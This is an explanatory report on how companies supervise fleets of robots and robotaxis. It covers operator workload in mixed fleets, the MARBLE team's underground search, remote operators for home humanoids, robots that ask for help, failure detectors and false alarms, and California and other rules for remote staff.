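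San Francisco wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that expand as their fleets grow, and to rehearse them with the city. In its filing, the city is especially concerned about earthquakes, which could start fires, block roads and force people to evacuate. A severe earthquake might also knock out the mobile network. Unusually many cars would then need help while the agents could not reach them, so a rehearsal that assumes a working data link would not test the worst case.

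## Why is a varied fleet harder to supervise than a uniform one?

Waymo can prepare one instruction about dark traffic signals for a whole area because its cars all do the same job. A company with many kinds of robot needs more instructions, and its supervisors face a wider range of questions. Robots in a fleet can differ in body, task, location, and software version.

Suppose the team with the cup-clearing robot goes into business and looks after 50 offices. It uses the original wheeled robot, a four-legged one that can climb stairs, and a humanoid. Between them they do 20 tasks, such as clearing cups and refilling the printer. Last week's software update has reached only half the robots, so two versions are in use. If every kind of robot can do every task in every office, there are 3 × 20 × 50 × 2 = 6,000 combinations of robot, task, office and software version.

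Ten five-minute runs of each combination would take 5,000 hours, and every new software version adds another 3,000 combinations. Checking each body, task, office and version once takes only 3 + 20 + 50 + 2 = 75 checks, but it can miss faults that appear only when two or more things coincide. For example, an update that makes the robots carry trays higher might cause trouble only in the one office with low lamps over its tables. Trying every task in every office once would take 1,000 runs and could still miss a fault that affects only the humanoid.

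Most of the 6,000 combinations are probably very similar. A robot that clears cups in 49 offices will usually manage in the fiftieth. But nobody knows in advance which combinations are the exceptions, so a supervisor on an ordinary shift is often the first to see one.

### What variety costs a supervisor

When a call comes from a different kind of robot than the last one, the operator has to remember how this kind moves, where its cameras point and which commands it accepts. Suppose remembering takes 30 seconds and answering the call takes another 60. If the fleet has three kinds of robot in equal numbers and calls come in random order, two-thirds of calls involve a switch, so the average call takes 80 seconds instead of 60.

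Twenty extra seconds can cause a long queue. In this invented example, three operators share the work, and each kind of robot makes 42 calls an hour:

| Arrangement | Average wait |
|---|---|
| Robots so alike that switching takes no time, one shared queue | 33 seconds |
| Three different kinds, one shared queue | Nearly 6 minutes |
| Three different kinds, one specialist operator for each | 2 minutes 20 seconds |

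The robots are equally reliable in all three rows. Specialists don't have to switch between kinds of robot, but one may have a queue while another is idle. With 23 specialists for each kind of robot, all as busy as before, the average wait is less than a second. A large company can therefore let its operators specialise with little delay, while a small company with a mixed fleet has to accept delays from either switching or queues.

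Variety also makes it harder to recognise trouble. A humanoid that pauses for three seconds before lifting a tray may be finding its balance, while a wheeled robot that does the same may be stuck. Operators learn these differences through repetition. An operator who handles 60 calls a shift for 220 shifts a year handles 13,200 calls, or about two for each of 6,000 combinations if the calls were spread evenly. With one kind of robot, one task and one software version, there would be only 50 combinations, and the operator would see each 264 times a year. Real calls would cluster around a few troublesome combinations, giving operators more practice with those and even less with the rest.

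Even a stop command affects each type of robot differently. A wheeled robot brakes and stays put, while a four-legged one lowers itself to the floor and a humanoid has to crouch or sit. An operator clearing a doorway for a fire crew needs to know which of them a firefighter could push aside.

Variety does protect a fleet against shared faults. If only half the robots received last week's update and a bug in it stops them, the other half keeps working. A company may accept running two versions for a while for this reason, though its operators then have to remember which version each robot has.

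### One supervisor and four robots underground

The US military research agency DARPA ran the Subterranean Challenge to speed up the development of robots that explore mines, caves and underground stations. In the final event, in 2021, each team had 60 minutes to search a course that combined all three settings. A team scored a point for each object, such as a backpack or a phone, that it identified and located to within five metres. Only one person per team, the human supervisor, could interact with the robots during the search.

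Team MARBLE, from the University of Colorado Boulder, came third with two wheeled robots and two four-legged ones. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush and colleagues, 2023) explains that the team used legged robots because they could climb stairs and explore quickly, and wheeled ones because each could carry six radio beacons and drop them along the way. The beacons let the legged robots report their finds without walking back to the entrance. The team judged that the combination did better than either kind could alone.

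It sent only four robots so that the supervisor could keep track of the data from all of them. A larger fleet might have explored faster, but the supervisor would have had less time for the problems of any one robot. Apart from launching the robots, the supervisor steered by hand five times:

| Robot | Reason | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legged | Enter a narrow cave corridor | 4 min | Reached new objects |
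| Legged | Get through dense fog | 9 min 58 s | Reached new objects |
| Wheeled | Keep it from leaving the course | 24 s | Precaution |
| Legged | Walk down stairs | 3 min 20 s | Failed because the link kept dropping |
| Wheeled | Keep it from leaving the course | 21 s | Precaution |

These interventions took about 18 minutes, and the first two led to eight of the team's 18 points. Both precautions were probably unnecessary because the software already treated the area outside the entrance as explored, but the supervisor took over anyway, as a cautious safety operator does in a test car.

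Steering was only part of the supervisor's job. Between interventions, the supervisor watched live video from the legged robots, checked reports of possible objects, and submitted 34 of them to the judges. The supervisor also spotted five objects in the robots' pictures that the software had missed. Steering took 18 of the four robots' combined working time of about 176 minutes, which gives a fan-out of about ten. A plan based on steering time alone would have more than doubled the fleet and left the supervisor no time to find the missed objects.

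Biggie and colleagues write that the supervisor spent most of the effort on problems the robots could not solve alone. Some of those problems depended on the type of body a robot had. Only a legged robot could get into trouble on the stairs, because the wheeled ones could not use them. The two robots that broke down late in the run also failed in different ways. A wheeled one had a hardware failure, which the team later blamed partly on vibration, and a legged one slipped on a slick rock and fell over.

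The run does not show how much of the workload came from variety, because no team of four identical robots was tested for comparison. Fog might have stopped any of the robots. With four wheeled robots, the supervisor would not have had to deal with stairs, but the upper and lower levels would have gone unexplored. A fair experiment would keep the number of robots and the rate of failures the same, change only the mixture, and measure how long the same people took to respond.

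The OFFSET commander could direct 100 mixed robots by giving orders to groups, but a group order would not have been enough to get a robot through the fog.

### One body in every home

A company that puts the same general-purpose humanoid in every home removes only the variety in the robots' bodies. Each robot still has to handle far more tasks and places than a robotaxi does. Frandino (2026), in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?*, describes homes as cluttered, unpredictable places where automation has struggled.

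The robotics company 1X plans to have people help its humanoid robot, NEO, with tasks it cannot do alone. *NEO Home Robot* (Jang, Sleeper and Børnich, 2025) announced that owners could book a "1X Expert" to guide the robot through any chore it does not know. It listed folding laundry among the tasks NEO would take on, but 1X's product page, *NEO*, uses laundry as its example of a complex task that an expert supervises remotely. Owners can also operate the robot themselves with a phone app and a virtual-reality headset.

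In an early demonstration for a Wall Street Journal reporter, NEO did none of its tasks autonomously, and people did all the work, according to Fortune (2025). For tasks such as vacuuming or cleaning a bathroom, a 1X employee uses a headset to access the robot's body and cameras. This is closer to remote driving than to the advice a Waymo agent gives, and it requires one person per robot.

Appointments make the work easier to plan because 1X can spread bookings over the day instead of serving a thousand owners at once. But the number of operators still grows with the number of robots. If 10,000 owners each booked an hour a week, 1X would need 250 people working 40 hours each. Fortune also noted that NEO sometimes falls over, and 1X can't predict when that will happen.

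A competing startup, Tau Robotics, already sends humanoids into homes with an operator for each one. *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning* (Maxam, 2026) reports that Tau charges selected customers $30 an hour. It usually brings two robots by minivan, and people at a central location operate them with some help from AI. If the price covers both robots, each operator brings in $15 an hour, before Tau pays for the robots or the minivan. Unless it raises the price, Tau probably needs each operator to handle several robots to make money.

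### What the customer agrees to

A remote operator in a home can see much more of someone's private life than an agent looking at a blocked street. The Jerusalem Post reports that 1X will ask buyers to agree that operators can look into their homes, and that its chief executive, Bernt Børnich, expects operators to do most of the work at first. Owners use an app to choose the tasks and set when an operator may take control. 1X has also promised to blur people's faces and let owners mark rooms the robot must not enter, according to The Robot Report.

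Buyers who put down a deposit in October 2025 agreed to much less specific terms. 1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025) require consent to the company's privacy policy but do not mention remote operation. Buyers join a waitlist with no promised date and see the terms of sale only when the company offers them a robot. They can read those terms and still withdraw, because the deposit is refundable until 14 days after the offer.

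Letting an operator take over is also different from letting the company use the recordings. In TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* (2025), 1X says that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO and that it does not sell their data. But the privacy lawyer Kathleen McGee warns that once a company has trained a model on someone's data, it is almost impossible to undo completely. An owner can avoid most of these problems by refusing operators altogether, but the robot is then limited to chores it can already do on its own. Even if the owner consents, a child's friend or a visiting plumber may not have agreed to appear on the operator's screen.

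Few people have had to make these choices yet. *1X to deliver humanoid household robot Neo to US customers in 2026* (heise online) reported that 1X had started full production of its household humanoid, NEO, in Hayward, California, and planned the first deliveries to private customers by the end of 2026. On 3 November, *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub* (Koetsier, 2026) still described NEO as "upcoming". *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reported that Tesla had postponed customer deliveries of its humanoid, Optimus, because of problems with its hands, durability and AI. Experts told CBS News that wider use in homes would take years (*Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen*).

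### A failure every 25 minutes

Humanoids do better in factories than in homes, which are less orderly. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Google DeepMind reported that a humanoid running its AI models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This was a proof of concept, announced in November 2026.

Suppose the robot makes one attempt a minute. A 4% failure rate then means a failure every 25 minutes, and ten such robots would have 24 failures an hour. If a person needs two minutes to deal with each, they are busy for 48 minutes of every hour, or 80% of the time. That is above the 70% at which operators in several studies began to perform worse, so eight robots would be safer.

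The robots could do much better if they detected their failures and tried again. If the second attempt also succeeded 96% of the time, both attempts would fail only once in 625 times, or about once every ten hours. Retrying works when a part slips out of the hand and lands back in its tray, but not when it rolls under the conveyor or when the robot has packed the wrong part without detecting the mistake.

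The 96% figure also applies to only one type of work. If the same humanoid did 20 tasks, each with a 4% failure rate, it would fail no more often, but the failures would be more varied. A supervisor who had learned to free a jammed part would also have to deal with torn bags and leaking bottles, and two minutes might no longer be enough for each failure.

### Six seconds per parcel

Supervision can be very efficient when the questions hardly vary, as in warehouses. Plus One Robotics makes software for robot arms that pick parcels. When the software's confidence in its next pick is too low, it sends a request to a remote worker called a crew chief, who sees the robot's view and chooses a parcel. The company's chief executive, Erik Nieves, told Robotics 24/7 in 2024 that an answer usually takes about six seconds. By comparison, MARBLE's supervisor averaged 217 seconds per intervention.

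The arms make at least 25 picks a minute. If one pick in 200 needs help (an invented rate), an arm makes a request every eight minutes. If each answer takes six seconds, one person's fan-out is 81. If the arms did many different jobs and each answer therefore took a minute, the fan-out would be nine, even though the arms would request help just as often.

Plus One keeps the questions similar partly by limiting what its robots do. Its systems handle only whole parcels. If a box bursts, the company does not want the arm to learn to pick up the loose items one by one, because the sorting machines further along can't handle them. When an arm picks up two parcels by mistake, one version of the system runs the conveyor backwards and drops them into a reject bin. The arm carries on, and a warehouse employee sorts out the parcels later.

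Nieves says that even an arm trained on every product in a building would work alone for about two days, until something arrived in new packaging. He sells remote supervision, so he has a reason to think that customers will always need it. But packaging does change, so a company cannot remove variety permanently.

### Where a common screen helps

A company can make different robots look similar to their supervisor. In the earlier rounds of the Subterranean Challenge, MARBLE used wheeled, tracked and flying robots. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (Ohradzansky, Rush and colleagues, 2021) describes one interface with a short list of commands, such as go to this point, return home and emergency stop. The supervisor did not have to work out how each robot would execute them. In the final, MARBLE's two kinds of robot had similar sensors, so their maps and pictures looked alike too.

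This reduces switching time. In the example with three operators, halving the extra 30 seconds would cut the wait in the shared queue from nearly six minutes to less than two. Standard questions, such as "Which of these parcels?" and "Which of these routes?", also reduce switching time because operators can answer them quickly whichever machine is waiting. The company can also measure how often operators get them wrong.

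A common interface doesn't remove the differences between robots, though. MARBLE's drones needed their own sensors and software to avoid obstacles above and below them. The team also had to write a new navigation system when it moved from mine tunnels to more complicated spaces, because the first one relied on corridors and junctions. A supervisor can't tell from a common "return home" button that one robot can manage the stairs on the way and another can't. People also have to pick up fallen robots, so a mixed fleet still needs field crew who know how to lift, restart and repair each kind.

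Standard questions also cover only the situations that somebody foresaw, and nobody had foreseen the fog underground. MARBLE's supervisor got the robot through by watching live video from its camera, which the team had not originally planned to provide and added with a simple change to the network settings. If a company replaces its video and manual controls with a menu of answers, its operators will be faster on most days but will have no way to help when the menu lacks the right answer.

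## Can robots decide for themselves when to ask for help?

Standard questions make each request quicker to answer. A company can also try to reduce the number of requests by having its robots ask only when they need help and by training them on the answers. Nobody then has to watch a robot that is working properly. Robots can already recognize fairly well when to ask for help if an instruction is ambiguous or a scene is unfamiliar, but they are bad at it when they make a mistake that their software does not detect.

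### Training on every rescue

Companies such as Waymo and Plus One were already practising what *Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) named "interactive fleet learning" and described mathematically. All the robots run the same policy, so a correction to one can improve the whole fleet. In Robohub's *Interactive fleet learning* (2023), Ryan Hoque explains that the robots request help because people get tired and can't monitor many robots at once.

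The algorithm repeats the same cycle at every timestep, which is one round of sensing and acting:

1. The software gives each robot a priority. Robots that are stuck and need a reset come first, then robots whose policy is uncertain, then robots at risk of getting stuck.
2. It assigns the available people to the robots with the highest priority. Each person stays for a minimum time, so that people don't keep jumping between robots. A robot with a priority of zero gets no help, even if someone is free.
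3. The person resets the robot or steers it. The system stores each steering action together with the situation the robot was in.
4. The policy trains on all the stored actions, and every robot uses the new version.

To measure uncertainty, the researchers trained several copies of the policy on different parts of the data and compared the actions they proposed. The robot probably doesn't need help if every copy would turn left, but it might if half would turn right. To measure risk, the researchers used another network to estimate how likely the robot was to get stuck soon.

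Early in training, the supervisors left stuck robots waiting and spent their time steering others. Resets produce no training data, and the policy was still so poor that a reset robot would soon have got stuck again.

Hoque and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated robots and 10 supervisors over 10,000 timesteps. The tasks were walking on two legs, walking on four, and turning a cube in a robotic hand. Their method achieved up to 8.8 times as many successes per unit of time spent helping as the four alternatives, which included allocating help at random and only resetting stuck robots.

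But the supervisors in the simulation were programs that had already learned the tasks. With four real arms pushing cubes and two real people supervising, the new method did only slightly better than the alternatives. One reason was that people often had several equally good ways to push a cube and chose among them arbitrarily, which made the policy look uncertain even where any choice would have worked.

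The method also needs enough people at the start. With one supervisor for 100 robots, the walking robots fell faster than the supervisor could reset them. This left no time for the steering that would have taught them to fall less. A company that cuts staff because it expects the software to improve could therefore delay that improvement.

The simulated supervisors also understood every situation perfectly and switched between robots instantly. *Networked Humanoid Intelligence* (2026), a survey of humanoids that work together, notes that the method assumes identical robots and ignores network delay. An operator who had to switch between different kinds of robot would get less done.

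More recent work removes some of the people from the cycle. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes up to 96 real robots that started with human demonstrations and corrections, then learned from their own successes. When a robot failed, the system took up to three seconds of recording from just before the end and searched successful runs for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the successful robots had done at those moments.

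On a phone-packaging task, success rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, which cut failures in 120 trials from 25 to two. People no longer had to provide new corrections, but they still reset the scene and marked each run as a success or a failure. If someone marks a badly packed phone as a success, the whole fleet can learn to pack phones badly.

### When does a robot need to ask?

A robot that asks for help at the slightest doubt needs almost as much human attention as one under constant supervision, but a robot that waits until it is completely lost will make many mistakes first. The designer therefore has to choose how uncertain the robot must be before it asks. A language model's stated confidence is an unreliable measure of that uncertainty because it can be high even when the model is wrong.

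*Conformal prediction* sets the threshold based on how confident the model was in the right answer in past cases. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) applied it in KnowNo, a system for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists four possible next actions, adds "an option not listed here", and gives each a probability. Every option at or above the threshold goes into a set of plausible actions. If the set contains exactly one action, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person.

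Suppose the team with the cup-clearing robot collects 19 past instructions, labels the right action for each, and wants the set to include the right action at least 90% of the time. The team ranks the robot's confidence in the right action across these cases, from lowest to highest. With *N* past cases and an allowed error rate of *ε*, the threshold is the confidence at rank (*N* + 1) × *ε*, rounded down. Here the rank is 20 × 0.1 = 2, so if the lowest three confidences are 0.08, 0.22 and 0.35, the threshold is 0.22.

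Now someone tells the robot to take away the mug, and there are two on the table:

| Possible action | Two mugs on the table | One mug on the table |
|---|---|---|
| Take the empty mug | 0.58 | 0.90 |
| Take the half-full mug | 0.31 | 0.02 |
| Take the glass | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Take the bowl | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| An option not listed here | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Result | Asks which mug | Takes the mug |

The threshold works because a new case, ranked among the 19 old ones, is equally likely to land in any of the 20 positions. The robot's confidence in the right action falls below 0.22 only if the new case lands in one of the bottom two, which happens 2 times in 20. If the team wanted 95% instead, it would have to use the lowest confidence, 0.08, and the robot would ask more often.

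In a test with 400 calibration cases, a mobile robot in an office kitchen had a target of choosing the right plan 85% of the time. It did so in 87% of trials and asked for help in 67%. With a simpler way of setting the threshold for asking, the robot needed help in 81% of trials to do equally well. A robot that never asked was right in only 62% of trials. The trials deliberately included ambiguous instructions, so a robot in ordinary use would probably ask less often.

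The method can compensate for a poor language model by asking for help more often. When Ren and colleagues replaced their model with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards certain answer letters, the system still met its target in tests without the robot, but it asked for help 86% of the time.

The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, not its execution. The kitchen robot completed only 76% of its tasks, because the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct plan. Ren and colleagues also assume that the robot has recognised the objects correctly and that the person answers correctly, so the guarantee would not hold after a false "No" like the one in Austin.

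New cases also have to resemble the calibration cases. A threshold calibrated on ordinary days may be useless in a blackout, when Waymo's cars needed a fleet-wide instruction instead. Even on ordinary days, 90% is an average. If one instruction in 20 involves glass, the robot could get all of those wrong and still meet its target by getting 95% of the others right.

### Asking in the middle of a movement

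KnowNo chooses from a short list, but many newer robots run *vision-language-action models*, policies that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025) point out in *INSIGHT* that errors in these movements often build up gradually. A gripper may drift a few millimetres at a time until it misses the cup, even though no single movement is clearly wrong.

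Karli and colleagues had people mark the steps at which a robot needed help, then trained a small network to recognise such steps from changes in the policy's uncertainty. With this network, the robot asked for help at 47% of the steps in failed runs and 5% of those in successful runs, compared with 12% and 3% when it used a conformal threshold on a single measure of uncertainty. The network was better at distinguishing failed runs from successful ones, but someone had to label every step, and people can disagree about when a robot needs help.

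Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, calibrate on complete tasks instead. Their software predicts how far the robot's next action is from what an expert would do, and requests help if the gap exceeds a set limit. To choose the limit, they run a set of calibration tasks with each candidate and count the failures. They discard any limit that might allow too many failures, then pick the remaining one that leads to the fewest requests for help.

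The robots asked for help at 21% to 49% of decision points on average, depending on the model. With the model that produced the most requests, the success rate rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the improvement came from asking at the right time.

These results are still far from what a large fleet needs, because a person who had to answer at half of all decision points would practically be operating the robot. On the longest tasks, the same model asked for help at two-thirds of decision points and succeeded only 43% of the time. The tests were in simulation, with another trained policy as the expert.

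Liu and colleagues also stored the expert's corrections for the robot to consult later. The robot asked for help less often as the store grew. But each update changed its behaviour, so the old limit no longer guaranteed the same success rate, and the researchers had to recalibrate with new tasks every time. A company that retrains its fleet every night would also need new calibration runs every night.

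### Detecting a failure in progress

A *failure detector* runs alongside the policy and raises an alarm if a task seems to be going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes one that reads the policy's internal signals. When a run is failing, these signals tend to drift into the same region whatever the task, so the detector can be useful even for tasks it was not trained on.

SAFE's developers tested it in simulation and on a real arm, with 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks. On new tasks in simulation, the better version gave a failed run a higher score than a successful one about 78% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They set the alarm threshold by conformal prediction on successful runs. This limits false alarms if new runs resemble those used to set the threshold, but it does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

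*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, which raises an alarm only when recent camera images look unlike those from successful runs and the policy's proposed actions are also unusually scattered. A new tablecloth alone should therefore not stop the robot. FIPER needs no examples of failure to train on. Römer and colleagues report that it predicted failures more accurately and earlier than existing methods in five simulated and real settings.

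*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) presents MIND, which also gives a reason for its alarm. It separates the policy's internal activity into features with names such as "gripper near the bowl" and "gripper closing next". If the second is active without the first, the robot is about to close its gripper too early. The explanation could save a lot of time, since remote operators understand a problem much faster when the robot reports what has gone wrong.

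On a real robot, MIND caught 8 of 11 failures in a task at a stove and raised a false alarm in 1 of 8 successful runs. The median alarm came two seconds before the operator stopped the robot. In a task with cups, it caught 8 of 14 failures.

A robot arm can stop itself within two seconds, but a remote operator needs longer to understand the scene. If stopping is safe, the alarm should therefore stop the robot first and then call a person. Even an alarm that comes before a failure can be too late to save the task. *RESCUE* (2026) argues for judging alarms by whether acting on them can still lead to success, not only by whether they predict failure.

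### A clock as a failure detector

Failed runs usually last longer than successful ones, because a test ends when the robot succeeds but otherwise continues to a time limit. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *EgoOddball*, wanted to know how much of a detector's score came from this difference. They compared FIPER with a clock that had no sensors and simply raised an alarm after a certain number of steps. The scores below are the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes left alone, so guessing gives 50%:

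| Task | FIPER | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | 66% | 73% |
| Stacking | 73% | 50% |
| PushT | 71% | 97% |
| Pretzel | 85% | 85% |
| PushChair | 97% | 100% |

On PushT, FIPER caught 98% of failures but also flagged 56% of successful runs. The clock caught every failure and flagged only 6% of successful runs.

The clock's alarms tend to come late, when there may be little left to save. On a measure that rewards early alarms, it never significantly beat FIPER and did clearly worse on two tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that these tests have not yet shown that detectors give useful early warning. The comparison suggests that a company should give every task a time limit, which costs almost nothing, and pay for a detector only if it catches failures that the time limit would miss or catches failures sooner.

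Developers also disagree about how early existing detectors can detect failures. SAFE's developers say it can potentially detect a failure before it happens. *ActProbe* (2026), which presents a rival detector that uses only the robot's planned actions, says SAFE cannot detect a failure until it occurs.

### 5,850 alerts a day

Even a good detector can create a lot of work in a large fleet. Suppose 1,000 robots each do 100 tasks a day and 1% of the tasks fail. That makes 1,000 failures and 99,000 successes. A detector that catches 90% of failures and falsely flags 5% of successes sends 900 real alerts and 4,950 false ones. Only 15% of the 5,850 alerts are real, and the detector still misses 100 failures.

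If each alert takes a minute, the company's operators spend 97.5 hours a day handling alerts, mostly for robots that were doing fine. To keep operators below the 70% workload at which performance starts to suffer, the company needs about 17 eight-hour shifts a day. This is still far less work than watching 1,000 robots continuously.

Changing the detector or the robots has very different effects:

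| Change | Alerts a day | Share that are real | Failures missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5,850 | 15% | 100 |
| Falsely flags 1% of successes, not 5% | 1,890 | 48% | 100 |
| Catches 99% of failures but falsely flags 15% of successes | 15,840 | 6% | 10 |
| Robots fail at 0.1% of tasks, not 1% | 5,085 | 2% | 10 |

Making the robots ten times as reliable cuts the alerts by only 13%, because most of them were already false. Operators would then see one real problem in every 57 alerts and could easily get used to dismissing them. A company that improves its robots therefore also has to reduce false alarms, or its operators will have nearly as many alerts to handle and less reason to pay attention to them.

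Small laboratory tests can't predict this workload. MIND had one false alarm in its eight successful runs at the stove, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.3% to 53% at the 95% confidence level. For this fleet, that would mean from about 300 to more than 50,000 false alerts a day.

### Mistakes that raise no alarm

The 100 missed failures are probably not random. A robot that mistakes a glass wall for open space may detect neither uncertainty nor an unfamiliar scene, so it will drive on without asking for help. It also won't request the correction that would teach it about glass, so interactive fleet learning can fix other mistakes but leave this one.

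A detector can miss the same things as the policy it monitors. FIPER uses the same image-processing network as the policy. This helps it respond to changes that affect the policy, but if the network produces the same output for glass and open space, neither the detector nor the policy can tell them apart. MIND missed all four failures in which the robot went wrong at the first cup, because those runs ended before reaching any state the monitor had learned to check.

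*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) contrasts detectors that use the policy's internal signals with those that monitor the robot from outside. Internal detectors can warn before anything looks wrong, but developers have to refit them for each policy. External detectors are more independent, unless they share the policy's camera or training recordings.

Adding detectors helps only if they miss different failures. Suppose a second one catches 80% of failures. If its misses are unrelated to the first one's, it catches 80 of the 100 that the first one missed. If it misses the same kinds of failures, it may catch none. A company can't tell which is true from their separate scores, so it has to test both on the same failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) combines a detector for erratic movements with one for lack of progress, but notes that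 some failures may fit neither category and that the combination can raise more false alarms.

A separate sensor is a stronger safeguard than a second network that uses the same images. A bumper can detect glass that every camera misses, but only once the robot touches it. The Volvo in Tempe had its own emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off because it conflicted with the experimental software. An independent check is useful only if the company also decides which system takes priority when the two conflict.

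Fixed limits on speed and force work even when no sensor or person has noticed the mistake. If the kitchen robot's arm always moves slowly and stops when it meets strong resistance, it is unlikely to hurt anyone by reaching for the wrong mug. The limits won't stop it from pouring away someone's coffee, though. They are also less useful for a robotaxi, which has to travel fast enough to be dangerous.

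### Checking the quiet robots

To find out what its detector misses, a company has to check tasks that raised no alarm. In the example, 94,150 tasks a day go unflagged, and 100 of them are failures. Reviewing recordings of 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged tasks a day, at 30 seconds each, takes a little over eight hours and finds about one missed failure.

That is far too few to catch most of the failures the detector misses, but enough to estimate how many there are. After 30 days, the reviewer would have found about 32 failures, and the company could estimate that its detector was missing between 70 and 140 a day. If an update raised the number missed to 300 a day, the reviewer would find about 22 in a week instead of seven.

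A reviewer who sees one failure in 1,000 recordings will probably become inattentive, like a safety operator in a reliable car. But here the company can safely add failures to test the reviewer, because the robots in the recordings have already finished. It could mix in 50 old failures a day and count how many the reviewer catches. A reviewer who catches 40 is probably missing about a fifth of the new failures too.

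Random checks may also provide better training data than the robots' own requests. In Hoque and colleagues' robotic-hand task, the policy trained with randomly allocated help later completed 7,360 tasks without further steering, while the policy trained with help that robots requested by priority completed 6,033. This is possibly because random help sometimes corrects mistakes the robot was not uncertain about. The priority method did better on the two walking tasks.

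The same recordings can help set the threshold for asking. If a company calibrates only on cases in which a robot asked for help, those cases won't resemble the robot's ordinary work, and the conformal guarantee no longer applies. A random sample, in which a person has marked the right action, includes the cases in which the robot was confident and wrong.

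## What do laws require of the people who supervise robots?

A company that runs robots decides how many people supervise them and what those people can do, within limits set by law. Laws differ on whether a particular person has to supervise, what that person must be able to do, what training or licence they need, and how many robots they may supervise.

| Rule | Who supervises | What they must be able to do | Training or licence | Robots per person |
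|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, remote drivers | People named to the state | Drive, stop and move the car | State permit, suitable licence, good record, training | No limit |
| California, remote assistants | Trained staff | Advise, stop and get the car moved | Any valid driving licence, training | No limit |
| Germany | A natural person | Approve manoeuvres, switch off the driving function | Technical qualification, licence, training | No limit |
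| China, trial guidance for taxis | A remote safety officer | Deal with emergencies | Transport qualification, training | Three |
| United Kingdom | A licensed organisation | Detect and respond to problems | Left to regulations | No limit in the Act |
| EU, mobile machinery | A supervisor | Stop, restart or move the machine to safety | None specified | No limit |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People whom the user assigns | Understand, override and stop the system | Competence, training and authority | No limit |
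| US drones, as proposed | An operations supervisor, sometimes a flight coordinator | Monitor flights and intervene | Training, experience or expertise | Decided case by case |

### California's two kinds of remote staff

California's rules of April 2026 are stricter for remote drivers than for remote assistants. The California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last draft before adoption, requires a company to give the department each remote driver's name and licence number. The driver also needs a state permit and a licence for that type of vehicle, held for at least three years. During those years, the driver must have received no more than one violation point and caused no crash that hurt anyone. A person convicted of drunk driving in the past ten years cannot be a remote driver.

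An assistant needs only a valid driving licence and training for each type of request. According to the California State Assembly, the department has confirmed that a foreign licence counts, so Waymo's agents in the Philippines can qualify. The Assembly also says in its paper that companies must tell the department who their assistants are, but the last draft appears to have dropped this requirement.

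The distinction between remote drivers and remote assistants therefore matters. The California DMV adopted SAE's definitions after companies objected that the proposed ones did not match industry usage. Under SAE's definitions, a remote driver performs at least part of the driving in real time. Someone who tells a car that a red light is green is an assistant under California's rules, though Koopman would call that driving.

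Both kinds of staff must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop and keep it there. They must also be able to get it out of the way when a police officer or firefighter asks. The California DMV applies the same standards to test cars and deployed cars.

The rules on fatigue are uneven. A remote driver of a heavy truck may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour shift. According to the Assembly's paper, remote drivers of lighter vehicles have no such limit, although a California taxi driver must take a six-hour break after 12 hours of driving. Companies must explain how they will prevent fatigue among remote drivers, but the section on assistants has no such requirement. This omission is strange because a tired assistant could easily misread the lights on a school bus.

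California also sets no supervision ratio. A company has to describe how it decides how many assistants must be available at a given time. The department can then ask whether the company has planned for a blackout, but the rule does not define what would be enough.

### What changes in 2028

On 30 September 2026 California's governor signed SB 1246, which takes effect on 1 July 2028. The enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) requires remote drivers to be in the United States and hold a licence valid for driving in California. The law's opening findings say that people who provide "remote input" must be in the country too, but the binding section covers only remote drivers, so Waymo can keep its assistants in the Philippines. Tesla is the only one of Markey's seven companies whose remote staff drive on public roads, and it already employs them in Texas and California.

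An earlier version of the bill would have required all remote workers to hold a California licence. The California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1246* (2026) pointed out that only state residents can get one, so companies could not have hired Americans living elsewhere. It also argued that assistants should not need an American licence because they do not drive.

The law adds duties for field crew, whom it calls local incident technicians. A company has to dispatch one immediately after a crash or when an emergency official asks. The Office of Senator Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of an autonomous vehicle that got stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer needed about 30 minutes to get into it and move it. The new law lets a city seek up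 to $10,000 for each commercial vehicle that obstructs an emergency operation for more than 30 minutes after an official requests a technician.

### The federal bill

No federal law sets standards for remote assistance. In March the Office of Senator Markey (2026) promised a bill "soon" on where assistants work, how long signals may take, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report. It did not mention a supervision ratio. Markey does not appear to have introduced the bill by early December. This Congress ends in January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will have to be reintroduced.

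Markey also asked NHTSA to investigate. In his letter, Markey (2026) accepted that remote assistants are "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He has separately backed the AV Safety Data Act, but that bill covers how failings of automated driving are reported and does not set standards for remote staff.

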